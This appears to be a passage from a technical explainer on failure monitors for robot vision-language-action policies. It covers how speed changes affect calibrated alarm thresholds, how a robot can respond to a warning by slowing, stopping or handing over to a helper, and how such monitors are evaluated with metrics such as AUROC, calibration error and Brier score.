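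A change of speed should also break exchangeability. This is a deduction, as there seems to be no published experiment that speeds up a policy and counts the false alarms from a conformal threshold. Suppose the band runs on clock time, and the robot in the example normally carries the cup for 10 seconds before setting it down. At double speed, it starts setting the cup down after 5 seconds, when the threshold is still 0.15. The normal score for that phase is 0.40, so a good attempt raises an alarm. At half speed, the robot is still carrying the cup after 15 seconds, but the threshold has already risen to 0.65, so a worrying score of 0.30 raises no alarm.

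Counting predictions instead of seconds avoids this if an engineer only shortens the time between targets and the robot still executes the same number of targets per chunk. The tenth prediction then comes at the same point in the task at any speed. Counting predictions doesn't help with a policy trained on retimed demonstrations, because each chunk covers more of the path.

A constant threshold can't be mistimed relative to the task, but it is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer attempt. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a longer attempt tends to have a higher maximum score simply because it is longer. If each prediction in a successful attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold, an attempt with 20 predictions would have a 9.5% chance of raising a false alarm. At half speed, the attempt would have 40 predictions and an 18%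 chance.

The scores may also change with speed, even at the same point in the task, as the agreement between old and new action chunks did in the SAIL tests. Correcting the band's timing would not remove this shift.

The closest evidence comes from attempts whose timing varied for other reasons. With a constant threshold, FIPER raised false alarms on 13% of successful attempts and caught 59% of failures. With the time-varying band, it raised false alarms on 16% and caught 72% of failures. Römer's group thinks that thresholds tied to the time step suffer when a policy does parts of a task in a different order or with inconsistent timing, but the difference in false alarms is small. Seligmann's group rejected time-dependent thresholds because the attempts in one of its tasks varied too much in length.

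**Recalibrating at each speed** is the most reliable remedy, and the tests used to plot a speed–success curve already supply the attempts. In ParcelStow, 100 attempts at a speed factor of 2 gave 53 successes, enough to set a false-alarm limit as low as 1.9%. At a factor of 2.5 no attempts succeeded, so no threshold can be calibrated, but the robot shouldn't run at that speed anyway. The installer shouldn't pool the speeds into one calibration set, because a pooled threshold limits false alarms only on average over the same mix of speeds. With a 10% limit, the rate could be zero in slow attempts and 20% in fast ones.

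**Indexing the band by progress** compares each score with those from the same point in the task instead of the same second. *Warped Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lacoquelle et al., 2024) does something similar for factory robots whose cycles vary in duration. It stretches and compresses the recordings to build a typical cycle, then scores each cycle against it. A runtime monitor can't wait for the end of the cycle, so it would have to estimate progress as the robot moves, for example from the distance the gripper has travelled. Multiplying elapsed time by the speed factor is simpler but fails if some phases don't speed up, like the grasping in ParcelStow.

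When the band is indexed by progress, a robot that gets stuck stops advancing along it, so its score may stay normal for that point of the task until time runs out. The monitor therefore needs a separate time limit for each phase, adjusted to the robot's speed. The installer still has to recalibrate if the scores themselves change with speed.

### Training and calibrating for changed conditions

The data can also include some of the expected changes. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for SAFE's classifier in *SAFECAST*. They added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the unchanged policy again, and used the new attempts to train the classifier and calibrate its band. For one simulated policy, π0, they calibrated on 53 successes under changed conditions and 45 under the original ones.

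They tested the monitors under further changes, including new objects and altered starting positions on a real arm. The results use F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real (precision) with the share of failures caught (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 for a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, next to the score for simply raising an alarm on every attempt.

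| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but on the real arm both did worse than an alarm that always sounds. That alarm scores well because more than half of the real attempts failed, but it would be useless in practice. For π0 on the real arm, the F1 values imply that SAFE caught only about a tenth of failures and SAFECAST about a fifth.

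The simulated π0 results also let us estimate how far the real false-alarm rate was from the nominal 10%. The policy failed in 35.7% of 2,406 test attempts, and Rajaprakash's group reports that nearly every version of the monitor caught all of the failures. On that basis, SAFE raised false alarms on about 27% of successes and SAFECAST on about 13%. Changing either the training data or the calibration data alone would have given about 15%. An installer who can't retrain a monitor may therefore get much of the benefit by recalibrating it.

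The monitors usually did worse when the group also included different lighting, tabletop colours and sentence structures than when it included only distracting objects and reworded instructions. SAFECAST also doesn't restore the formal limit on false alarms, because the changes a robot meets in use won't match the mixture in the calibration set. None of the added changes involved speed.

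## Acting on a warning: slow down, stop or ask for help

An alarm is only useful if the robot then does something better than carry on. Slowing down often does little to help a learned policy, because many failures have nothing to do with speed. It can also make the policy less reliable if the policy learned at a faster pace. The robot could instead hold still, back up, try again, or hand control to a person or a stronger model, but these responses have requirements of their own.

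### Delicate steps and likely failures

Lowering a cup onto the rims of two others is delicate because an error of a few millimetres makes it fail, but a policy that has learned the step well may still be very likely to succeed. By contrast, carrying an unfamiliar wine glass across an empty table needs little precision, since almost any path would do. The robot may still have gripped the glass so badly that it will drop it whichever path it takes.

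Action entropy can have opposite implications in the two cases. DemoSpeedup (Guo et al.) slows the robot where action entropy is low, while FIPER treats high entropy as a warning. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that high entropy comes largely from variety in the task, so it can also be harmless.

A robot that slowed down whenever entropy was high would therefore slow down in open space, where it has the most freedom, but not while setting the cup down. It needs one signal to set its speed and another to decide whether to continue.

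### How FreeSpeed slows a robot without losing accuracy

*FreeSpeed*, published in October 2026, takes its pace signal from the planned motion alone. It needs no retraining and leaves the low-level controller's settings unchanged. For each pair of consecutive steps in an action chunk, it computes

direction change = 1 − cos(angle between the two steps)

The signal, I, is the largest value in the chunk. It is near zero when the gripper moves in a straight line and rises when the path turns or wobbles. In demonstrations of five simulated tasks, it peaked during grasping and placement, partly because operators hesitate and make small corrections there. The policy learns to reproduce these corrections.

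FreeSpeed then changes both the number of commands and their length. For a speed factor of 0.5, it turns every predicted step into two commands. Plain slowing would make each command half as long as the original step. FreeSpeed multiplies the length by

f = f_c + (f_s − f_c) × exp(−50 × I)

where f_s applies to a straight path and f_c to a sharply bent one. When slowing, f_s equals the requested speed factor and f_c is closer to 1. When speeding up, f_s is 0.9 times the requested factor and f_c is 1. At a requested factor of 2, f is 1.8 on a straight path, 1.37 if the sharpest turn is 10 degrees and 1.04 if it is 20 degrees. Even a modest turn is enough to bring the steps back to almost their original length. In both directions, then, the step lengths move back towards the demonstrated ones where the motion is delicate.

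The researchers compared FreeSpeed with plain slowing on several sets of tasks. Each cell in the last three columns gives the success rate with plain slowing, then with FreeSpeed.

| Tasks | Original speed | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.3 | Factor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated pick-and-place tasks | 89% | 84%, 90% | 74%, 90% | – |
| Four tasks on a real robot | 94% | 83%, 96% | 66%, 94% | 55%, 90% |
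| Three simulated Robomimic tasks | 74% | 67%, 73% | 62%, 76% | 59%, 68% |
| Simulated chains of five instructions | 63% | 63%, 63% | 61%, 62% | 63%, 63% |

Slowing the robot to 0.3 times its normal speed, with no other change, lowered the average success rate by 15 percentage points on the ten simulated tasks (50 attempts per task) and by 28 points on the real robot (20 attempts per task). The effect varied widely among the simulated tasks. Success at putting a bowl in a drawer fell from 96% to 46%, while success at putting a mug on a plate rose from 64% to 74%.

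FreeSpeed's task is easier than the table suggests, because it slows the robot less than plain slowing does at the same requested factor. At a factor of 0.3, the ten simulated tasks ran at 0.40 of the original speed on average with FreeSpeed, compared with 0.33 with plain slowing. This difference doesn't explain FreeSpeed's higher success rate, because plain slowing at a factor of 0.5 ran faster than FreeSpeed at 0.3 (0.57 of the original speed) and still succeeded less often (84% against 90%).

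The losses probably occurred for the same reason that fast motion is risky, which is that the images differ from the training data. The policies in the first two rows take in eight consecutive images, which in slow motion are nearly identical, as if the arm had almost stopped. The policy in the last row takes in one image at a time, which may be why it lost little, though the study did not isolate this cause.

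FreeSpeed also worked when the speed changed during an attempt. When the researchers picked a new random speed factor before every chunk, one policy succeeded 90% of the time and another 97%, about the same as at their original speeds. A monitor could therefore probably change the speed partway through a task without causing a failure.

The requested factor can't replace a safety-rated speed limit when a person is near the robot, because it is only a target for the average pace. On the real robot, a requested factor of 0.2 gave an average speed of 0.40, and the arm moves closest to its original pace around grasps and placements.

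### When slowing down helps

Slowing down helps most when speed is causing the problem. If a robot runs at a speed factor of 2 and its hand starts to trail too far behind the target, returning to the original speed removes the cause and restores the conditions in which the policy has proved reliable. Below the original speed, a policy can be less reliable. The best ParcelStow policy failed in 16% of attempts at half speed and in none at the original speed.

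Slower motion also makes contact gentler, since halving the speed halves the peak force of a collision. This can justify slowing down even if it makes failure somewhat more likely. When a robot is feeling for the edge of a shelf, for example, a few more failed placements might be acceptable if fewer glasses break.

Slowing down doesn't help a robot when the instruction is ambiguous. If someone asks for "the glass" and there are two on the table, the robot will deliver the wrong one half the time at any speed. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity in the wording of a task from a policy's inability to carry out the action. The robot can resolve ambiguous wording by asking a question, but a policy that can't carry out the action needs new training data.

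*SCALE* (2026) responds to uncertainty by sampling more varied actions instead of slowing down. In one of its examples, the policy's most probable path runs straight into a bowl. Because uncertainty is high, SCALE samples more widely and picks a path that passes over the bowl. Slowing down on the original path would have softened the collision but not prevented it. The example shows that the method can work, but wider sampling is risky near anything fragile, since some actions have a low probability because they are bad.

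### Holding still, backing up and trying again

Holding still is the simplest response for an arm bolted to a table with nothing in its gripper. The arm needs only a pose it can keep and someone or something to end the wait. Holding still works less well if the arm is already pressing on an object, because a spring-like controller keeps pushing towards its last target. The controller should then either reset the target to the hand's current position or back the arm away.

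A walking robot can't simply freeze. In the middle of a step its weight may be outside the area that its foot supports. Treat the robot as a stiff pendulum with its centre of mass 0.8 metres up and 2 centimetres past the edge of the foot. The distance then grows as

distance = 2 cm × cosh(t / √(0.8 / 9.81))

and reaches 33 centimetres after one second. The robot would be falling before anyone had read its request for help. It has to finish the step and reach a stable stance first, which means that it still depends on its balance controller when the policy directing it is in doubt.

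A full cup poses a milder version of the problem. Braking at 2 metres per second squared makes the coffee rise about 8 millimetres at one side of a cup 8 centimetres wide. Braking at 0.5 metres per second squared reduces the rise to 2 millimetres, but a gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second then needs 25 centimetres to stop instead of 6. A robot that carries drinks therefore needs earlier warnings than one that carries empty cups. If it will have to wait for minutes, it should also put the cup down, provided it can do so reliably.

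Backing up, or retracing the last part of the path, is a good way out of a near miss because the space the arm has just left is usually free. It is unsafe if the scene has changed, for example because the gripper has hooked a cable or a person has reached into that space.

Trying again is easy and works well when failures are a matter of luck, but often they are not. Suppose a policy succeeds nine times in ten in 80% of scenes and once in ten in the other 20%. Its first attempt succeeds 74% of the time. A failure makes it more likely that the scene is one of the hard ones, so the chance of success falls to 35% on the second attempt and 14% on the third. These figures assume that failed attempts leave the scene unchanged, which is optimistic. One retry is reasonable here, but a third attempt would usually be wasted. *CollabVLA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that asks a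 person for guidance when it is uncertain or has failed repeatedly.

### Handing over for a few seconds

Asking for help takes someone's time, so a robot should be selective about when it asks. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed and calls an expert when that probability is low.

The estimate starts with an approximate count of how many situations in the successful demonstrations resemble the present one. For every moment in those demonstrations, the researchers draw a random list of +1s and −1s and train a small network to reproduce the list from the VLA's internal activity. The network can match the list exactly if a situation occurs only once, but if four almost identical situations have four unrelated lists, the best it can do is output their average, whose entries are closer to zero. For n similar situations, the average squared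 entry is 1/n, so a large output suggests that there are few similar situations. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after it.

A simple curve turns the average score so far, u, into a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(α × u − β))

Fitting the constants α and β requires a small set of attempts that includes failures. The method is sensitive to speed because it uses the step number. If the robot takes twice as many steps at half speed, the network will compare each moment with a later stage of the demonstrations.

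The researchers tested the handover on 300 simulated attempts. The expert was another policy, which took control once, for up to four chunks, and then handed it back. Without help, 266 attempts succeeded. Helping in the 30 attempts with the lowest confidence raised this to 284, while helping in 27 random attempts raised it only to 269. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly found that its robot's success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher when it asked for help because it was uncertain than when it asked at random.

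With handovers in 90 attempts, VLAConf reached 276 successes, eight fewer than with handovers in 30. The difference may be chance, or an interruption may sometimes spoil an attempt that was going well. The result for 30 handovers also somewhat overstates what a working robot would achieve. Huang's group chose which attempts to help by looking at confidence over complete recorded runs, while a working robot has to decide before the attempt is over.

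### A larger model as the helper

The helper can also be a general-purpose AI model that is more capable but much slower. In *Calibrating World Action Models* by Li, Han and colleagues (2026), the helper is an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It locates objects with a colour and depth camera and calls ready-made actions such as grasping, placing and sweeping. The fast policy is a world action model, which learns to predict the robot's actions and how the scene will change.

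The Judgment-in-the-Loop method adds a small read-only component to the fast policy. Before the robot executes a chunk, this component estimates the probability that the whole task will succeed. It learns from attempts labelled only as successes or failures, and adds 1.6 milliseconds per chunk. If the probability falls below a threshold, the agent takes over from wherever the robot is. The policy regains control when the probability reaches a second threshold, 5 percentage points higher. This gap prevents control from switching back and forth when the probability hovers around the first threshold.

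On a real arm, the fast policy succeeded in 44% of 150 attempts at sweeping up paper, tidying a table and stacking blocks. When the agent controlled 30% of the chunks, success rose to 82%, compared with 89% when the agent did everything. Three other ways of sharing control, with the same 30% limit on the agent's share, reached 66% to 70%.

In one attempt at sweeping, the agent corrected a bad grip that neither slowing down nor holding still would have fixed. The policy had gripped the brush by the tip of its handle, and without help the brush drooped and slipped out. With the monitor running, confidence fell, and the agent laid the brush down, gripped it nearer its centre of mass and returned control to the policy, which finished sweeping.

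Acting on a warning takes time. The simulated tests recorded the average length of an attempt, and the hourly figures can be calculated from that if failures take no extra time to clear.

| Who controls the robot | Success | Time per attempt | Successes per hour | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 39.8% | 16.8 s | 85 | 129 |
| Fast policy, with agent takeovers | 74.5% | 31.4 s | 85 | 29 |
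| Agent | 88.4% | 94.6 s | 34 | 4 |
| Policy retrained on takeovers | 63.4% | 17.3 s | 132 | 76 |

Takeovers prevent more than three quarters of the failures but don't change the number of successes per hour, so they are worth having only if a failed attempt does harm beyond the time it takes.

The last row comes from using the agent's successful interventions as training data. They are useful examples because they begin in exactly the situations that the policy handles badly. Training on the same number of chunks from attempts that the agent controlled from start to finish gave only 54.3%. But retraining can also damage skills that the policy already has. Li and Han's group models the expected change in success as

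change = (1 − α) × (c − p)

where p is the policy's success probability before retraining, c is the success rate of the behaviour learned from the interventions, and α is the share of the old behaviour that survives. With α = 0.5 and c = 0.6, a situation with a 20% chance of success gains 20 percentage points, and one with a 90% chance loses 15. The system therefore keeps the old policy and switches to the retrained one only when confidence is low. Using the retrained version all the time cost 24.6 points in the conditions that the old policy had mastered. With switching, the loss was 0.4 points.

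### The Munich robot that stops and waits

The Technical University of Munich's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (23 November 2026) describes a robot that asks people for training data. "If the robot isn't sure what to do, it simply stops," says Ralf Römer, one of the researchers. A person then works through the unfamiliar movement with the robot, and the recording is added to its training data. The university says this reduces the amount of training by up to 20%.

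The announcement doesn't name a paper, but its description of the uncertainty estimate matches work by Römer and colleagues on disagreement between two copies of a policy. It also describes adding a small module for each new skill so that training doesn't overwrite old skills, which matches *CLARE*, from the same university.

SAVE, the method in the paper on disagreement, examines possible starting scenes before the arm moves, rather than stopping the robot in the middle of a task. It picks tasks at random, favouring those with the highest average disagreement, and requests a demonstration from the most uncertain scene within each chosen task. Always taking the most uncertain scene overall would use too many demonstrations on a few unusual ones.

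On three real tasks, 150 demonstrations chosen this way brought average success to 47%, counting partial credit for completed stages. Other selection methods reached 22% to 39% and needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match SAVE, if they matched it at all. The university's 20% figure may come from dividing those 30 demonstrations by 150.

This is good evidence for asking people to demonstrate what the policy handles poorly. It does not test stopping and waiting, or the university's statement that the robot learns without putting people at risk. At the error rates already given for the group's disagreement monitor, a robot whose policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts would stop needlessly about 17 times, stop rightly 6 times and miss 4 failures. That is tolerable in a laboratory that wants demonstrations anyway, but a packing station would need somebody standing by.

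### How much time a warning leaves

All of these responses work only if the alarm comes early enough. If the monitor runs every 0.2 seconds, it makes ten checks during a 2-second approach, but only five if the robot moves twice as fast.

The number of checks that can still prevent a collision falls faster, because the robot also needs room to stop:

useful checks = (length of approach − stopping distance) / (speed × time between checks), rounded down

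Suppose the approach is 1 metre long. The stopping distances from the earlier example are 0.21 metres at 0.5 metres per second and 0.55 metres at 1 metre per second. At the original speed, seven of the ten checks come early enough for the gripper to stop in time. At double speed, only two of the five do. A monitor that smooths its score over many predictions, as Seligmann's does, would hardly have begun to react after two checks. A monitor that takes a long time over each check has the same problem. Li and Han's group measured 412 milliseconds per check for STAC, and the faster gripper travels 41 centimetres in that time.

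Slowing a robot down adds few extra checks unless the time between checks stays the same. The policy on FreeSpeed's real robot executes 12 steps at 30 per second, so it takes in new images every 0.4 seconds. In the 1-metre approach, that gives three useful checks at 0.5 metres per second. Halving the speed would give nine if the checks stayed 0.4 seconds apart. But plain slowing turns the 12 steps into 24 commands, and the robot executes all of them before the next prediction, so the checks are 0.8 seconds apart and only four are useful. An installer who slows a robot to monitor it more closely should also make it take in new images more often, and then test it again, because a shorter execution horizon changes how the policy behaves.

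### Choosing a response

If the monitor outputs a trustworthy probability of success, q, the installer can work out when asking is worth it. Let F be the time that a failure costs and h the time that help takes. Assuming the help works, the robot should ask when

(1 − q) × F > h

If help takes 15 seconds and a failure wastes a minute, the robot should ask when q, its chance of success, is below 75%. If a failure breaks something worth ten minutes of work, it should ask below 97.5%. Many monitors give only a score rather than a probability, so the choice has to depend on what kind of trouble the robot is in and what it is doing.

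| Situation | Response | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delicate step, familiar scene, normal failure score | Use the speed that worked best in testing, often the demonstrated one | A speed–success curve for that step |
| Score rises while running faster than the demonstrations | Return to the original speed | Enough distance left, and a threshold set for that speed |
| Unclear instruction | Ask before moving | A person who can answer |
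| Unfamiliar object, gripper empty | Hold still, then hand over | A stable pose, and a person or stronger model |
| Missed grasp, nothing damaged | Back up, retry once, then ask | A free path back and a way to detect the miss |
| Unexpected contact | Stop pushing and retreat | Force sensing and a free path back |
| Full cup in the gripper | Brake gently, set it down, then ask | An earlier alarm and a reliable way to set it down |
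| Robot in mid-step | Finish the step, stand or kneel, then ask | A balance controller that works without the policy |
| Person too close | Safety-rated stop, whatever the score | Certified sensors and a safe stopping procedure |

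## Testing whether the robot's self-assessment can be trusted

The rule for when a robot should ask for help works only if the robot's estimated chance of success is close to the real one. Many papers on failure monitors don't test this and instead report how well the failure scores rank attempts or how often the alarms are right. A monitor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Some shortcuts, such as counting seconds, can also produce good results without detecting anything about the robot's behaviour.

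### Ten attempts and five measures

Suppose a monitor outputs a failure probability several times a second while a robot stacks cups, and raises an alarm when the probability passes 0.5. The table shows ten invented attempts. A person watching the videos marked when each failure began.

| Attempt | Outcome | Highest failure probability | Alarm | Failure begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 | 3 s | 5 s |
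| B | failed | 0.8 | 9 s | 6 s |
| C | succeeded | 0.7 | 7 s | – |
| D | failed | 0.6 | 6 s | 4 s |
| E | succeeded | 0.4 | – | – |
| F | failed | 0.3 | – | 8 s |
| G, H | succeeded | 0.2 each | – | – |
| I, J | succeeded | 0.1 each | – | – |

AUROC measures how well the score ranks failures above successes. The four failures and six successes make 24 failure-success pairs, and the failure has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875.

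Balanced accuracy evaluates a monitor at one alarm threshold. It averages the share of failures caught (3 of 4) and the share of successes that raised no alarm (5 of 6), which comes to 79%. Plain accuracy can mislead when failures are rare. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Timeliness is how early or late each alarm comes relative to the start of the failure. The alarm came 2 seconds early in A, 3 seconds late in B and 2 seconds late in D, an average of 1 second late. This average leaves out F, which never triggered an alarm. A monitor's average can therefore improve if it misses failures it would otherwise have caught late.

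Predicted failure probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the robot actually fails. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups attempts with similar predictions and averages the gap between each group's mean prediction and its actual failure rate, weighted by group size. The five highest predictions average 0.68, and three of those five attempts failed (0.60). The five lowest average 0.18, and one failed (0.20). The gaps are 0.08 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.05.

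The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0:

Brier score = average of (prediction − outcome)²

The score is 0.145 here, and lower is better. It falls when the probabilities are more accurate and when they separate failures from successes more sharply.

A hand-over curve measures usefulness. It plots the success rate against the share of attempts that the robot hands to a helper, starting with those that have the highest failure probability. If the helper always succeeds, the curve looks like this:

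| Share handed over | This monitor | Random choice | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 40% | 90% | 76% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 84% | 100% |

The third hand-over is unnecessary because C would have succeeded anyway. Like the VLAConf result, this curve is slightly optimistic because it ranks finished attempts.

### Well calibrated, but unable to rank

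Four of the ten attempts failed, so a second monitor could output 0.4 every time. Its predictions match the actual failure rate, so its ECE is zero. But it gives every attempt the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its hand-over curve is the same as for random hand-overs. A third monitor might halve all the original scores, which keeps the ranking but makes the probabilities less accurate.

| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | ECE | Brier score |
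|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.875 | 79% | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.240 |
| Original, halved | 0.875 | 50% | 0.185 | 0.206 |

Doubling the halved monitor's scores restores the original, but the constant monitor can't be repaired. If the success rate is p, a monitor that always reports p has a Brier score of p × (1 − p). A monitor that doesn't score lower than this gives probabilities that are no better than reporting the average every time.

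This explains an apparent conflict in the research on VLAs' token probabilities. Zollo and Zemel (2025) concluded in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* that these probabilities are already informative confidence signals, but in *SAFE* the probabilities ranked attempts little better than guessing.

Zollo and Zemel averaged the token probabilities before the robot's first movement and treated the result as the probability of success. They tested four vision-language-action models (VLAs), including compressed versions of one of them, on groups of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They ran 500 attempts for each of the 22 combinations of model and task group. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between predicted and actual success rates, ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. For OpenVLA and one other model, the error tended to be lower where the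 policy succeeded more often.

But in all 22 combinations, the Brier score was worse than p × (1 − p), the score for always answering with the measured success rate p. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 88% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.06. Its Brier score was 0.108, while always answering "88%" would have scored 0.106. On the hardest group, LIBERO-10, it succeeded 53% of the time and scored 0.398, compared with 0.249 for always answering "53%". The comparison favors the constant answer, because it uses the success rate measured in the same test.

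A poor Brier score alone doesn't prove that the ranking is poor, because bad calibration could hide a good ranking. The two can be separated approximately:

Brier score ≈ miscalibration − resolution + p × (1 − p)

Resolution measures how much the actual success rate differs between attempts with high and low confidence. For OpenVLA at full precision, the published figures imply a resolution of about 1% to 3% of p × (1 − p). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, that corresponds to an AUROC of around 0.6, close to what *SAFE* reported. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that alarms based on OpenVLA's token probabilities had a balanced accuracy of only 49% to 53%. The studies therefore largely agree that token probabilities are of little use for predicting which attempts will fail, even though they can be near the average success rate.

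Attempts to improve the calibration had the same limit. When Zollo and Zemel averaged OpenVLA's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, its ECE on one group of tasks fell by 40%, from 0.088 to 0.053, but its Brier score fell by only 3%.

Calibration improved over an attempt until about halfway, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was usually widest, and then levelled off or got worse. A policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even after the cup has fallen. The researchers located the halfway point using each attempt's final length, which can't be known while the robot is still working.

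### Shortcuts that a test has to rule out

A monitor can score well by recognising the task instead of the failure. Liu and colleagues tested their monitor, ReAP, on eight tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 20% of attempts at the hardest task and 72.5% at the easiest. At the published success rates, a monitor that only recognised the task and reported that task's average failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.74. If it raised an alarm on every attempt at the four hardest tasks, its balanced accuracy would be 71%. But it would give every attempt at a given task the same score, so it would be useless for deciding which of them to interrupt.

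Testers should compute AUROC separately for each task and hold some tasks out of the monitor's training. In tests by Park and colleagues on a real arm moving cubes, SAFE's MLP had a balanced accuracy of 99% on familiar tasks and 80% on new ones. Their own monitor, which learns to find the most suspicious moment in each failed attempt, fell from 97% to 91%. When Liu's group held out three simulated tasks, ReAP dropped to 68%, only 2 points above random network distillation.

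Elapsed time is another shortcut, as it was in one of the benchmarks used in *SAFE*. In Liu's LIBERO-10 tests, every failed attempt lasted 535 frames. If all the successful attempts finished by frame 400, a timer set to raise an alarm then would have a balanced accuracy of 100%, even though its alarms would often come long after the robot had dropped the object.

Some papers use time-weighted accuracy to penalise late alarms. Liu's version gives each detected failure a credit of 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the length of the attempt. The final score is the average of two numbers, the mean credit over all failures and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. The timer would score 0.63, almost the same as the 0.62 that SAFE's MLP scored on OpenVLA's attempts. Any test of a monitor should include a timer as a baseline, with its limit tuned on separate attempts. Cutting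 all attempts to the same length, as in *SAFE*, is another safeguard.

The monitor also has to work when the scene or the instruction changes. The tester should change the camera position, the object and the wording of the instruction one at a time, using the same starting positions, and record both successes and alarms. A good monitor raises more alarms only when a change causes more failures. Even rewording the instruction requires new attempts, because it can change the robot's movements. In the calibration study, OpenVLA's first movement after a rewording matched the original exactly in only 10% to 43% of cases, not counting the gripper command, although most differences were small.

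### High AUROC and constant warnings

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, changing only the camera image between conditions, with 20 attempts per task in each condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut success from 57% to 17%.

They then trained a simple linear classifier on the VLA's internal activity to recognise the moments just before a failure. Within failed attempts, it ranked the last 15 steps before the failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Disagreement between actions sampled from slightly shifted images had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

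The result is much weaker than it looks. The training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier could partly recognise situations it had already seen. Steps before a failure also tend to come late in an attempt, and the authors acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting task progress or poor image quality. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, and did not retrain the classifier, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

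A third change, to the colours, caused no failures in 100 attempts, so it couldn't be used to test whether the classifier detects failures. This is strange, because 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images failed.

The alarms were also too frequent. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from attempts with unaltered images. On those same attempts, the best classifier gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt. The warnings were brief and active during only 2.6% of steps, but a robot that stopped for each one would repeatedly interrupt its task.

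### Marking when a failure begins

A single success-or-failure label for a whole attempt can't show whether an alarm came in time. It also makes poor training data, because it marks the normal first half of a failed attempt as a failure. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) reviewed 500 simulated attempts by each of three VLAs, frame by frame. They marked when the robot first clearly deviated from the task and, if it recovered and succeeded, when it was back on track.

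Labeling every attempt by hand is slow, so the method uses few hand labels. It first trains a classifier on rough labels computed from features of the planned motion, such as disagreement between successive action chunks and unusually small or large movements. People then label only the attempts the classifier is least certain about, roughly 15% of those available for the training tasks.

The table shows the AUROC for the MLP version of each monitor on seven tasks that were not used in training. In the moment-by-moment figures, every time step counts as a separate case.

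| Policy | Whole attempts: SAFE | Whole attempts: FailureSpot | Moments: SAFE | Moments: FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| π0-FAST | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| OpenVLA | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The human labels made a large difference for π0 but not for OpenVLA, where neither monitor ranked whole attempts much better than guessing. The timer shortcut may also inflate the moment-by-moment figures, because the latest moments come mostly from failed attempts.

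The rough labels help explain why motion alone is an unreliable warning sign. A classifier trained only on them had an AUROC of 0.31 on moments from π0's attempts at new tasks, so it usually ranked failing moments below normal ones. On π0-FAST, the same method reached 0.73. When π0 fails, it often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp and its successive plans agree well, whereas π0-FAST more often swings the arm about. A monitor that checks for erratic motion will catch the swinging but miss the repeated grasps.

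### Why some uncertainty monitors score near chance

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with several existing monitors. Three, STAC, Diff-DAgger and ACCEL, use only uncertainty in the policy's actions. Diff-DAgger uses the error that a diffusion or flow policy is trained to minimise, and ACCEL is based on how a flow policy turns random numbers into a motion. Fast-WAM is a world action model. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over nominal false-alarm limits from 5% to 25%.

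| Monitor | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, RoboTwin | Fast-WAM, RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 57.8% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Diff-DAgger | 53.1% | 56.0% | 46.0% |
| ACCEL | 77.7% | 64.4% | 55.6% |
| Random network distillation | 87.4% | 73.3% | 58.5% |
| FIPER | 86.6% | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| SAFE, MLP | 86.9% | 66.8% | 55.9% |
| ReAP | 86.5% | 78.5% | 77.9% |

For π0.5, the three uncertainty monitors and SAFE's MLP all did worse than the 71% achievable by recognising the task. The exception among the uncertainty monitors was ACCEL on π0.

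Balanced accuracy can also be near chance because the threshold is bad, even if the detector ranks attempts well. On π0's attempts, STAC caught 94% of failures but also flagged about 78% of successes, although the nominal limits on such false alarms averaged 15%. STAC might still rank attempts reasonably well, but we can't tell because the comparison doesn't include AUROC.

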